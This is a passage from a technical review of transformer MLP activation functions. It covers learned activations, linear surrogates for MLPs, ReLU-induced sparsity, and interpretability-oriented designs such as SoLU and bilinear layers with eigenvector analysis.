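Yip and colleagues measured the difference between the real neurons' sum and the integral, using the $|z|/2$ part of ReLU. They also proved an upper bound on this error that holds for all inputs. The table gives both as percentages of the integral's average size.

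| Circle ($n$) | Actual error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

They found the actual error by trying every input. To prove a limit on the error, they treated each neuron as a rectangle under the curve being integrated. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's width limits its error. The proven limit is the sum of these limits, with an allowance for output angles that aren't exactly double the input angles. Calculating it takes computation proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the model on any input.

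An error limit below 100% proves that the integral describes some of what the MLP computes. But the limit is at least ten times the actual error, partly because it doesn't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles cancelling out.

The explanation fits most models of this kind but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those 100 models had 358 circles in total, and for 82% of the circles, all the measured errors were below 10%.

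The integral also leaves something out. The factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$ should make the logits weak for some pairs of inputs. However, the formula $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ fits the main model's logits better without this factor ($R^2$ of 0.98) than with it (0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to the linear part of ReLU. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and the linear part passes this signal straight on to the logits. There it adds a positive multiple of

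$$-\cos(k(a-b))\,\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

When $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is close to zero, $\cos(k(a-b))$ is close to −1, so the extra term supports the right answer exactly where the main term is weak. According to Yip and colleagues, the model would still work with only the $|z|/2$ part, but the linear part makes it more reliable.

### Learned activation functions

Researchers can also let training choose the activation function. Fang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers with Learnable Activation Functions*, gave each layer its own rational function, a ratio of two polynomials:

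$$F(z) = \frac{\sum_{j=0}^{5} a_j z^j}{1+\big|\sum_{k=0}^{4} b_k z^k\big|}$$

The coefficients $a_j$ and $b_k$ are learned along with the weights, and the form of the denominator prevents division by zero. The experiment used a 12-layer model in the style of BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, trained on English Wikipedia. The rational functions started as close approximations of GELU and added only 108 parameters to the model's roughly 110 million.

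By the end of training, every layer had a different curve, and none looked like GELU or any other common activation function. Some curves rose and fell instead of always rising. Perplexity was slightly better, at 5.00 compared with 5.18 for GELU. Starting the curves from ReLU instead gave 5.08, and starting them from a straight line made training fail.

The advantage was sometimes larger after fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, the learned functions raised the average score from 78.7 to 79.4 with all the training data, and from 48.1 to 53.8 with only 100 examples per task. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, they raised the score from 72.3 to 74.5 with all the data, but were slightly worse than GELU with 100 or 300 examples. Fine-tuning changed the curves in the top layer most. For two of the tasks, that layer's curve became almost flat at zero, which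 suggests that its MLP was contributing very little. The comparison used only one pretrained model of each kind. Pretraining took 16 hours with the learned functions, compared with 12 for GELU.

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) allowed a much wider range of shapes by using splines, which here are curves made of short straight segments, typically with 122 adjustable points between −20 and 20. To keep the curve from fitting the quirks of a single model, they shared it across several models with different random seeds and trained the curve and the weights on different examples. They then fixed the curve and trained new models from scratch, so any improvement had to come from its shape.

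On artificial tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, the new models learned two to three times faster than a GPT-2-style baseline with GELU, and their results varied less between runs. But the curves were highly specialised. Few of the benefits carried over to other artificial tasks, where many of the curves did worse than GELU.

On language, the learned curves resembled a short burst of a sine wave, which is very different from GELU, but they made little difference to accuracy. On TinyStories, next-token accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.6 percentage points for ten of twelve model sizes, and by just over 2 points for the other two. Curves that started as GELU stayed close to it and gave results between those of GELU and the wave-like curves. Replacing SiLU inside a gated MLP with a learned spline helped by a similar amount. The curves also transferred well between collections of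 text and code.

GELU therefore isn't the best activation function even for language, but very different curves give nearly the same performance. Code benefited more than ordinary text when the gain is measured relative to GELU's improvement over a linear MLP. Teney and colleagues suggest this is because code, like the artificial tasks, has a more systematic structure. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the advantage on TinyStories shrank as training went on, so it might disappear in a model trained on far more text.

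## How much MLP nonlinearity a trained model needs

If very different activation functions give language models nearly the same accuracy, a trained MLP might not need one at all. To test this, one can replace the whole MLP with a linear surrogate and measure how much the model's perplexity rises. For many layers of small models, the rise is only a few per cent, but in a few layers the nonlinearity is essential. Even where the average rise is small, predictions for some tokens get much worse.

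### Fitting a linear surrogate

Simply deleting the activation function gives a poor surrogate. A ReLU neuron with an input of −4 writes nothing, but without ReLU it would write −4 times its writing direction. It is better to look for the matrix $A$ and constant vector $b$ that come closest to the MLP's real outputs. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, does this with ridge regression, which minimises

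$$\sum_i \lVert A x_i + b - y_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised vector that the MLP receives for token $i$, and $y_i$ is the MLP's output. The last term penalises large weights slightly, which keeps the solution stable when the inputs hardly vary in some directions. The solution has an exact formula. With bars for averages and tildes for differences from the average,

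$$A = \Big(\sum_i \tilde y_i \tilde x_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i \tilde x_i \tilde x_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar y - A\bar x$$

Balogh used 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, with λ = 0.01.

A straight line fitted to a single GELU neuron captures the overall trend but misses the bend. For inputs of −2, 0 and 2, GELU gives −0.05, 0 and 1.95. The best-fitting line has slope 0.5 and gives −0.36, 0.64 and 1.64.

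Fitting the surrogate by gradient descent instead of computing it with the formula can greatly understate how well it approximates the MLP. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, tried both methods on the second MLP of GPT-2 Small. After 3,000 training steps, the surrogate fitted by gradient descent explained only about 25% of the variance in the MLP's output, while the exact solution explained 95%.

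### The cost of replacing one MLP

Balogh replaced one MLP at a time in six models, left everything else unchanged, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest replacement | Most expensive replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | Layer 8, +1.6% | Layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | Layer 5, +0.4% | Layer 31, +3.7% |
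| Pythia 160M | 5 of 12 | Layer 5, +8.6% | Layer 2, +118% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 of 24 | Layer 12, +3.1% | Layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 6 of 16 | Layer 6, +7.4% | Layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 of 32 | Layer 10, +1.9% | Layer 0, +513% |

Replacing any one MLP in GPT-2 Large with a linear layer raises perplexity only slightly. In Pythia 2.8B, replacing any one of the MLPs in layers 7 to 15 raises perplexity by less than 4%, but replacing the first MLP multiplies it by six. The first MLP's nonlinearity matters much less in GPT-2 Large, where replacing that MLP raises perplexity by only 1.8%.

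Replacing several MLPs at once raises perplexity much more than replacing just one, probably because the surrogates' errors compound. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any single MLP in layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by between 1.6% and 2.5%, but replacing those in layers 10 to 13 together raised it by 17.9%. Replacing twelve middle layers' MLPs together raised it by 246%.

### A close fit and a low cost

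If replacing an MLP with a linear surrogate barely raises perplexity, the MLP may be nearly linear, or it may contribute so little that even a poor imitation does no harm. Whipp's measurements help to distinguish these explanations because they include both the share of the output variance that the surrogate explains ($R^2$) and the rise in perplexity. The three models in the table each have 12 blocks and vectors of 768 entries. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M use GELU, while Llama 160M, a small model with Llama's design, uses SwiGLU. The number in brackets is the rise in perplexity, in points rather than per cent.

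| Block | GPT-2 Small | Pythia 160M | Llama 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 (+2.6) | 0.92 (+52) | 0.96 (+76) |
| 1 | 0.95 (+1.1) | 0.45 (+63) | 0.47 (+19) |
| 10 | 0.67 (+5.5) | 0.86 (+12) | 0.56 (+8.8) |

Replacing Llama's first MLP with its surrogate ruins the model, even though the surrogate explains 96% of the variance. The surrogate for GPT-2 Small's first MLP fits worse but does very little damage. This is partly because $R^2$ gives the most weight to the outputs that vary most. In block 2 of GPT-2 Small, the surrogate explains 99.6% of the total variance, but almost all of that variance lies in one direction. For the median output coordinate, the surrogate explains only 16%.

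A surrogate can also fit an MLP poorly and still raise perplexity relatively little. In two MLPs of TinyLlama 1.1B, the surrogate explained just 4% to 7% of the variance, yet replacing either MLP with its surrogate raised perplexity by only 15% to 26%. Balogh's results for larger GPT-2 models suggest that the middle MLPs of GPT-2 Small should be nearly linear, but Whipp's surrogates explained as little as 22% of the variance there. Some of Balogh's surrogates may therefore have raised perplexity little because the model can do without much of the MLP's output. Comparing each surrogate with an ablation of the same MLP would show whether this is so, but Balogh's tables don't include ablations.

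Whipp also tested whether products of two linear readings account for what the surrogate misses. Adding 16 such products to the surrogate raised $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in the median block and by at most 0.13. Sixteen is few compared with the 3,072 hidden units in these MLPs, so the test doesn't rule out a larger sum of products.

### Costs on individual tokens

Balogh also measured how much the loss on each token changed when the surrogate replaced the real MLP. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median change was an increase of 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. An increase of 0.45 cuts the probability of the correct token by more than a third, for example from 0.50 to 0.32.

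These few tokens can account for the whole average increase in loss. If the loss rises by at least 0.45 on 5% of tokens, those tokens add at least 0.0225 to the average, which raises perplexity by about 2.3%. That is roughly the full increase from replacing one middle MLP in GPT-2 Medium, so small gains and losses on the other 95% of tokens must nearly cancel out. The nonlinearity therefore matters a great deal on about one token in twenty, even though replacing it raises perplexity by only about 2% overall, and a correct answer may depend on those tokens.

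A model could save computation by using the real MLP only for the tokens that need it. For each layer, Balogh trained a gate that uses the MLP's input to route each token to either the surrogate or the MLP. The simplest gate is a logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of the input's entries with a threshold. For training, Balogh usually labelled the half of the tokens least harmed by the surrogate as safe for it. In the GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Larger gates did no better in GPT-2 Medium.

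The gates are poor at telling safe tokens from unsafe ones. Given one of each, a gate in GPT-2 Medium would pick the safe one only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Gating still works because most mistakes do almost no harm. In 4 layers of GPT-2 Medium and 11 of GPT-2 Large, it even lowered perplexity below the original model's. But the largest improvement was 0.25%, and Balogh chose the best of several gates for each layer, so some of these improvements could be due to chance.

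At first the gates seemed to separate function words, such as "the", from content words. To test this, Balogh listed 221 vocabulary entries whose average penalty for using the surrogate in layer 12 was above 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. Of the 149 entries that also appeared in a different set of Wikipedia articles, only 47 were still above the threshold, and 40 did better with the surrogate than with the MLP. The correlation between the old and new penalties was 0.041 on these articles and −0.062 on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction. Thirteen properties of the token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the penalty in the three layers examined.

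A fixed list of words is clearly no use for deciding when to skip the MLP. Balogh also concludes, more strongly, that the need for nonlinearity depends on context and not on the word, but the evidence for this is weaker. Averages over ten occurrences are very noisy when the harm from skipping the MLP is so skewed. A word with one value of 0.6 and nine of zero would make the list, and by chance alone about 40% of words with ten occurrences would include at least one value above 0.45. The gate results don't clearly support the conclusion either. In layer 12, a gate given only the token's embedding did almost as well as one given only the contribution of context (0.568 against 0.575, where 0.5 is guessing). Context had a clear advantage only in the last layer (0.605 against 0.567).

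### Whether some MLPs are harmful

Balogh makes the bolder claim that the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". The evidence comes from replacing all four MLPs with surrogates and fine-tuning the rest of the model on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
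| Original | 22.98 | – |
| Four surrogates, no fine-tuning | 27.09 | +17.9% |
| Four surrogates, fine-tuned | 20.64 | −10.2% |
| Four surrogates, trained further | 19.9 | −13.5% |
| Original MLPs, fine-tuned | 19.6 | −14.8% |
| Surrogates and MLPs mixed by a gate | 19.00 | −17.3% |

GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia, so almost any version of the model would improve with further training on it. The 10.2% improvement after replacing four nonlinear MLPs with surrogates should therefore be compared with the result of ordinary fine-tuning on the model that kept its MLPs. That model did better than the one with four surrogates, even after the surrogate model was trained further. On this evidence, the four MLPs were slightly useful.

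Only the gated version beat ordinary fine-tuning, by about 3%, and it keeps all four MLPs. On average, its gates gave the MLP a weight of 36% and the surrogate 64%. It also has more parameters than the control, because it adds the surrogates and 262,000 gate weights. The result suggests that adding a linear path can help the model fit Wikipedia text. If the MLPs had been harmful, removing them completely should also have helped, but it did not. Balogh tested this on one model and does not report how much results vary between runs.

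The results on LAMBADA are also unfavourable. Perplexity there was 38.6% higher than the original's after fine-tuning with four surrogates, and 19.7% higher in the gated version. It was already 36.7% higher before any fine-tuning, so the surrogates caused much of the increase. They raised perplexity about twice as much on fiction as on Wikipedia, perhaps because Balogh had fitted them to Wikipedia. Balogh attributes the LAMBADA results to the model specialising in Wikipedia's style, but there is no LAMBADA figure for the ordinary fine-tuned model, so the effect of specialisation is unknown.

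Whipp ran a similar control on GPT-2 Small and found a much larger gap. With a surrogate in place of the second MLP, 200 steps of fine-tuning only the surrogate brought perplexity to 6.9 points below the original model's 64.25. The same amount of fine-tuning with the original MLP in place brought it to 20.7 points below. The original MLP has eight times as many parameters as the surrogate, so its advantage may come partly from its size rather than its nonlinearity.

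### Linearity between successive layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, report something that sounds even stronger. They compared the residual stream before and after each block in GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other models, and found that a fixed matrix predicts one from the other almost perfectly. Their score is

$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert^2$$

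where the rows of $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the tokens' vectors before and after the block. Each set of vectors is centred and scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1. A score of 1 means that the block acts as a linear map, and the scores were around 0.99.

Most of this comes from the residual connection, which carries the earlier vector forward. If a block's output is always perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long, predicting no change leaves 0.01/1.01 of the squared length unexplained, so the score is at least 0.99. The score would be this high however nonlinear the block was, even if its output were random.

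Razzhigaev and colleagues give this explanation themselves. The blocks' outputs had small norms compared with the residual stream, and when they subtracted the earlier vector and tried to predict only what the block had added, the scores fell considerably. In some layers of OPT 1.3B, they also found that the linear prediction was very wrong for a small number of tokens, which resembles the skewed effects that Balogh later measured.

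Linearity is hard to treat as a sign of waste because of how it changes with training. The linearity score fell during pretraining in all the models the researchers followed, so the models became less linear as they learned. The researchers also trained two small models with a penalty that kept each token's vector pointing in a similar direction from layer to layer. The layers became less linear, and the larger model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers suggest that the layers may have compensated for the penalty by using more nonlinearity.

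### GELU's shape as an explanation

Balogh suggests that MLPs are nearly linear because GELU is nearly straight for inputs above about 1 or below −3, and the small deviations should average out over thousands of neurons.

ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so all its nonlinearity comes from switching between the two sides. A ReLU neuron behaves linearly only if its inputs stay on one side. GELU is smooth, but a straight line fits it about as well as it fits ReLU. If a neuron's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the best straight line explains 72% of the variance in GELU's output and 73% in ReLU's.

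The averaging argument doesn't always hold either, because a trained network can arrange its neurons so that their linear parts cancel. This happens in the main sum over neurons in Yip and colleagues' modular addition network. Bilinear MLPs, whose success Balogh also cites, aren't linear, because they multiply two linear functions of the input.

Whipp's results are direct evidence against the explanation. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M both use GELU and have the same width and depth, but their second MLPs have $R^2$ values of 0.95 and 0.45. The pattern across layers was stable when Whipp replaced Wikipedia with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, so the choice of text isn't responsible. The comparison doesn't establish Whipp's conclusion that linearity is learned and not a product of the architecture, because the two architectures differ in other ways. In Pythia, attention and the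 MLP read the same vector in parallel, whereas GPT-2's MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. Balogh thinks this is probably why Pythia's MLPs are harder to replace, but no one has tested it by training two models that differ only in this respect.

### Replacing GELU or SiLU with ReLU

Replacing an MLP's activation function with another is a milder change than removing it, because the MLP stays nonlinear. The aim is usually to make the model faster by switching to ReLU, which outputs exact zeros, so a computer can skip the parts of the output matrix that those zeros would multiply. The share of activations that are zero is called the activation sparsity.

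*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2023) trained OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using ReLU, GELU, SiLU and a function between SiLU and ReLU. All the models reached very similar accuracy, but they all used normalisation. Jha and Reagen found that ReLU does clearly better than GELU without LayerNorm.

They then put ReLU into two trained models and fine-tuned them on 30 billion tokens, about 3% of the number used in Llama's original training. The table shows accuracy averaged over nine tasks.

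| Model | Activation function | Sparsity | Billion operations per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | GELU (original) | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B | ReLU | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | SiLU (original) | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B | ReLU | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |

Both models lost a little over one point on average, but Falcon lost more than five on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. Some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning rather than ReLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned versions with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differed by no more than about 1.5 points. However, Falcon scored only 26% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

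Mirzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that, with fine-tuning, a model can learn to work without slightly negative gate readings, which ReLU sets to zero in every neuron. This seems to conflict with Kong and colleagues' finding that SwiGLU models depend on these readings, but Kong and colleagues did no retraining.

Llama ended up much less sparse than Falcon because more of its inputs to the activation function were above zero. The distribution of these inputs hardly changed during fine-tuning, so Mirzadeh and colleagues could predict the effect of moving the threshold. Using ReLU(z − 1) in Llama set about 95% of activations to zero, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary ReLU.

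### Sparse MLPs in recent models

Some recent models use squared ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and $z^2$ for positive ones. NVIDIA chose it for the expert layers of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model with 31.6 billion parameters. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured an average sparsity of 92.7% in an older NVIDIA model, Nemotron-H 8B. In a 162-million-parameter model, sparsity rose from about 50% to 82% during training, although nothing in the loss encouraged it. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) also reports sparsity above 90% for squared ReLU and describes its quality as comparable to GELU's.

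In a very small GPT, Shvetsov and colleagues found that squared ReLU gave a lower loss than ReLU or GELU in three training runs. Squared ReLU needed LayerNorm or RMSNorm to work well. It also made the largest activations in early layers even larger, though clipping them reduced the harm.

Sparsity can be much higher if training encourages it. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated MLPs with 5,632 hidden units each, using ReLU in the gate and a small penalty on the size of the activations.

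| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% |

With the penalty, each token activated an average of 39 hidden units per layer in the smallest model and 24 in the largest, so more than 99% of the units were zero. The 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster with software written to exploit the zeros. However, accuracy on seven tasks is a fairly coarse measure. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Cetin and colleagues say that cross-entropy loss rose by at most 2% at penalties up to slightly above this one. If the loss were 2.5, a 2% increase would raise perplexity by about 5%.

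Shvetsov and colleagues concluded that performance drops sharply above about 70% sparsity. Most of their experiments used image models, and they set the sparsity level directly. A model trained with a sparsity penalty can instead keep more units active where they reduce the loss most, which may be why Cetin and colleagues' models tolerated much higher sparsity.

In models that use SiLU or GELU, few activations are exactly zero, but many are small enough to discard. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's critical sparsity as the largest share of activations that can be set to zero with at most a 1% drop in performance. Critical sparsity tends to rise with model size.

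The fraction of zero activations inside an MLP is larger than the fraction of the whole model that is idle. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) makes this point about designs with more than 90% sparsity in parts of the MLP. One of them, Falcon, needed only 38% less computation with 94% of its activations at zero.

An MLP can be highly sparse and still very nonlinear, for example if it uses a different 1% of its neurons for each token. A plain ReLU MLP is exactly linear as long as the same neurons are active, so its nonlinearity comes from changes in which neurons are active from one token to the next.

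The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens. In Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the layer's average. Fragments of web addresses and words like "doesn", which make the next token easy to predict, activated the fewest neurons. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most, as did the first few tokens of a text, which have little context before them. Under the strongest penalty, which reduced accuracy, the average fell below one active neuron per layer, but a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred.

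## Activation functions chosen to make MLPs interpretable

Researchers usually choose an activation function to lower a model's loss or make it faster, but some have looked for one that makes the MLP easier to explain while performing nearly as well. The softmax linear unit makes each neuron more likely to respond to a single concept. The bilinear MLP lets researchers calculate from the weights how a layer combines its inputs, even when individual neurons don't respond to single concepts.

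### The softmax linear unit

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat heads and the fronts of cars in an image model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, favour an explanation called superposition. On this view, a model needs to represent more features (properties of the input, such as being in German) than it has neurons, so it stores many features as overlapping patterns across neurons. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are present at once.

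Their activation function, SoLU, penalises such patterns. GELU is approximately its input $z$ times a sigmoid of $1.7z$, which lies between 0 and 1. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Large pre-activations therefore suppress small ones. The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). SoLU also shrinks patterns that are spread over many neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) both have length 4. After SoLU, the first has length 3.55 and the second 0.88. This favours representing each feature with its own neuron.

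SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU restored performance. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the resulting models performed like ordinary ones at most 5% larger or smaller, and their loss was usually within 0.01 of that of an ordinary model of the same size. Performance on most tasks was similar, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

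### Human ratings of neurons

To test whether SoLU helped, Elhage and colleagues rated 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and 60 from each matching ordinary model. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly and spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. Raters did not know which model a neuron came from.

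In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the benefit probably comes from the LayerNorm.

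The SoLU models also helped Elhage and colleagues make some discoveries in early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In middle layers, one neuron responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

### Information in small activations

The raters looked at activations before the extra LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives them after it, and LayerNorm can undo SoLU's suppression of spread-out patterns. In the eight-neuron example, SoLU reduces each 2 to 0.44. LayerNorm then produces (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the same output it would have produced from the original vector.

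SoLU's denominator is the same for every neuron, so LayerNorm always cancels it:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(z)) = \text{LN}(z \odot e^{z})$$

The model would therefore behave identically with the elementwise function $ze^z$ in place of SoLU, apart from rounding and LayerNorm's small constant. The denominator changes only the numbers the raters saw. Because of the exponential, $ze^z$ still amplifies large pre-activations more than small ones, turning 4 and 2 into about 218 and 15, so some pressure to use single neurons remains.

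Elhage and colleagues worried that the model's small activations contained hidden features, which LayerNorm then enlarged. One of them checked about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with those words. Hidden features would produce this pattern, but the check was informal, and the person doing it knew which activations were which.

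*Softmax Linear Units* treats the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out patterns and recovered when LayerNorm restored them. However, the LayerNorm was originally added to make training easier, and easier training could also explain the recovery.

They later lost confidence in the ratings as well. Strong activations show whether a neuron has a single meaning when it is very active, but a design that optimises for this may only move the neuron's other meanings into weaker activations. SoLU made neurons look more interpretable on this test, but it is unclear how much more of the computation anyone could explain as a result.

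### Writing an MLP as a sum of products

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed a design that does not depend on neurons having clear meanings. The problem with ordinary activation functions is that the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. Suppose three features contribute 2, 3 and −4 to a ReLU neuron's input, so its output is 1. Separately, they would give outputs of 2, 3 and 0, and in pairs they would give 5, 0 and 0. Adding the separate effects and correcting for each pair gives 0, so the remaining 1 comes from an interaction that appears only when all three features are present.

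A bilinear MLP never has such a remainder. If hidden unit $a$ has reading directions $g_a$ and $u_a$ and writing direction $w_a$, the output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_a (g_a\cdot x)(u_a\cdot x)\,w_a$$

When $x$ is a sum of features, multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each feature multiplied by itself and one for each pair of features, so no term involves more than two features.

Sharkey used this to extend the approach of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* beyond attention-only models. In a one-layer transformer, ignoring normalisation, the MLP's input is the current token's embedding plus what attention adds from other tokens. The MLP's output then splits into products of the current token with itself, of the current token with attended tokens, and of attended tokens with each other.

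### From the weights to eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned Sharkey's proposal into a method for reading a layer's weights:

1. Multiply out the formula above, so that output entry $k$ is $\sum_{ij} B_{kij}\,x_i x_j$, where $B_{kij} = \sum_a w_{ak}\,g_{ai}\,u_{aj}$. The numbers $B_{kij}$ form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array with one matrix for each output entry.
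2. Choose an output direction $c$ to explain, such as the one that raises the score for a particular word. The weighted sum of matrices $Q = \sum_k c_k B_k$ gives the layer's output in that direction as $x^\top Q x$.
3. Replace $Q$ with $\tfrac12(Q + Q^\top)$. This makes the matrix symmetric without changing the output, because $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are equal.
4. Find the eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the output becomes

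$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The simplest example is a single hidden unit that multiplies two inputs, $x_1x_2$. Its matrix and the symmetric version are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The symmetric matrix has eigenvalues ½ and −½, with eigenvectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The formula therefore gives

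$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

For the input (3, 2), this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. For (3, 0), both terms are 2.25 and cancel. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore suggests that the layer detects whether two features occur together.

The decomposition is exact, and computing it requires no data. If only a few eigenvalues are large, their eigenvectors give a short approximate description of what drives the chosen output. Every term is a square, so the layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Adding biases before the multiplication removes this restriction by allowing linear and constant terms, and the method still works if we add an extra input fixed at 1.

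### What the weights of image classifiers show

Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. In the digit model, the main eigenvectors look like recognisable strokes when drawn as images. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues detect evidence against a 5, such as a curve where the top stroke should be. In the clothing model, some eigenvectors detect edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

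Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and keeping only a few for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Models trained from different random starts had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The method also revealed overfitting in models trained without added noise, where some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image.

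To test whether the eigenvectors matter causally, Pearce and colleagues used them to design patterns that would make the model misclassify other digits as a chosen digit. They calculated the patterns without running the model. Adding these patterns to images reduced accuracy much more than adding the same patterns with their pixels shuffled.

In another test, a model had to classify images by whether they resembled a hidden target picture or its negative. Researchers had previously worked out the rule a conventional network had learned, but they needed the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector showed the target. The method clearly succeeded here, though the rule suits it unusually well because a squared term responds equally to a picture and its negative.

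### What the weights of language models show

Language models lack obvious output directions like "this is a 5", except at the last layer. Pearce and colleagues therefore took directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers treat these directions as features and interpret each one from the text that activates it.

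In a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, one output feature is active after words like "not" and makes positive words like "good" more likely. Its largest interactions are between features for negation and features for negative sentiment, and neither kind interacts much with itself. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the ½ and −½ in the example above. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions nearly cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive term outweighs the negative one, so the layer reverses the expected sentiment after "not".

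The two eigenvectors predict this feature's activation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example.

They found simple structure more widely, in the 33-million-parameter model and in two others with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most output features, an approximation from just two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's true activation, calculated only on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 means that the approximation explains a little over half of the variance.

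The result also depends strongly on the autoencoder. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely improved. The layer's weights didn't change, so the simplicity depends partly on which directions researchers choose to explain. The method also isn't fully independent of data in language models, because the autoencoder learns its directions from examples.

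### The cost of leaving out the activation function

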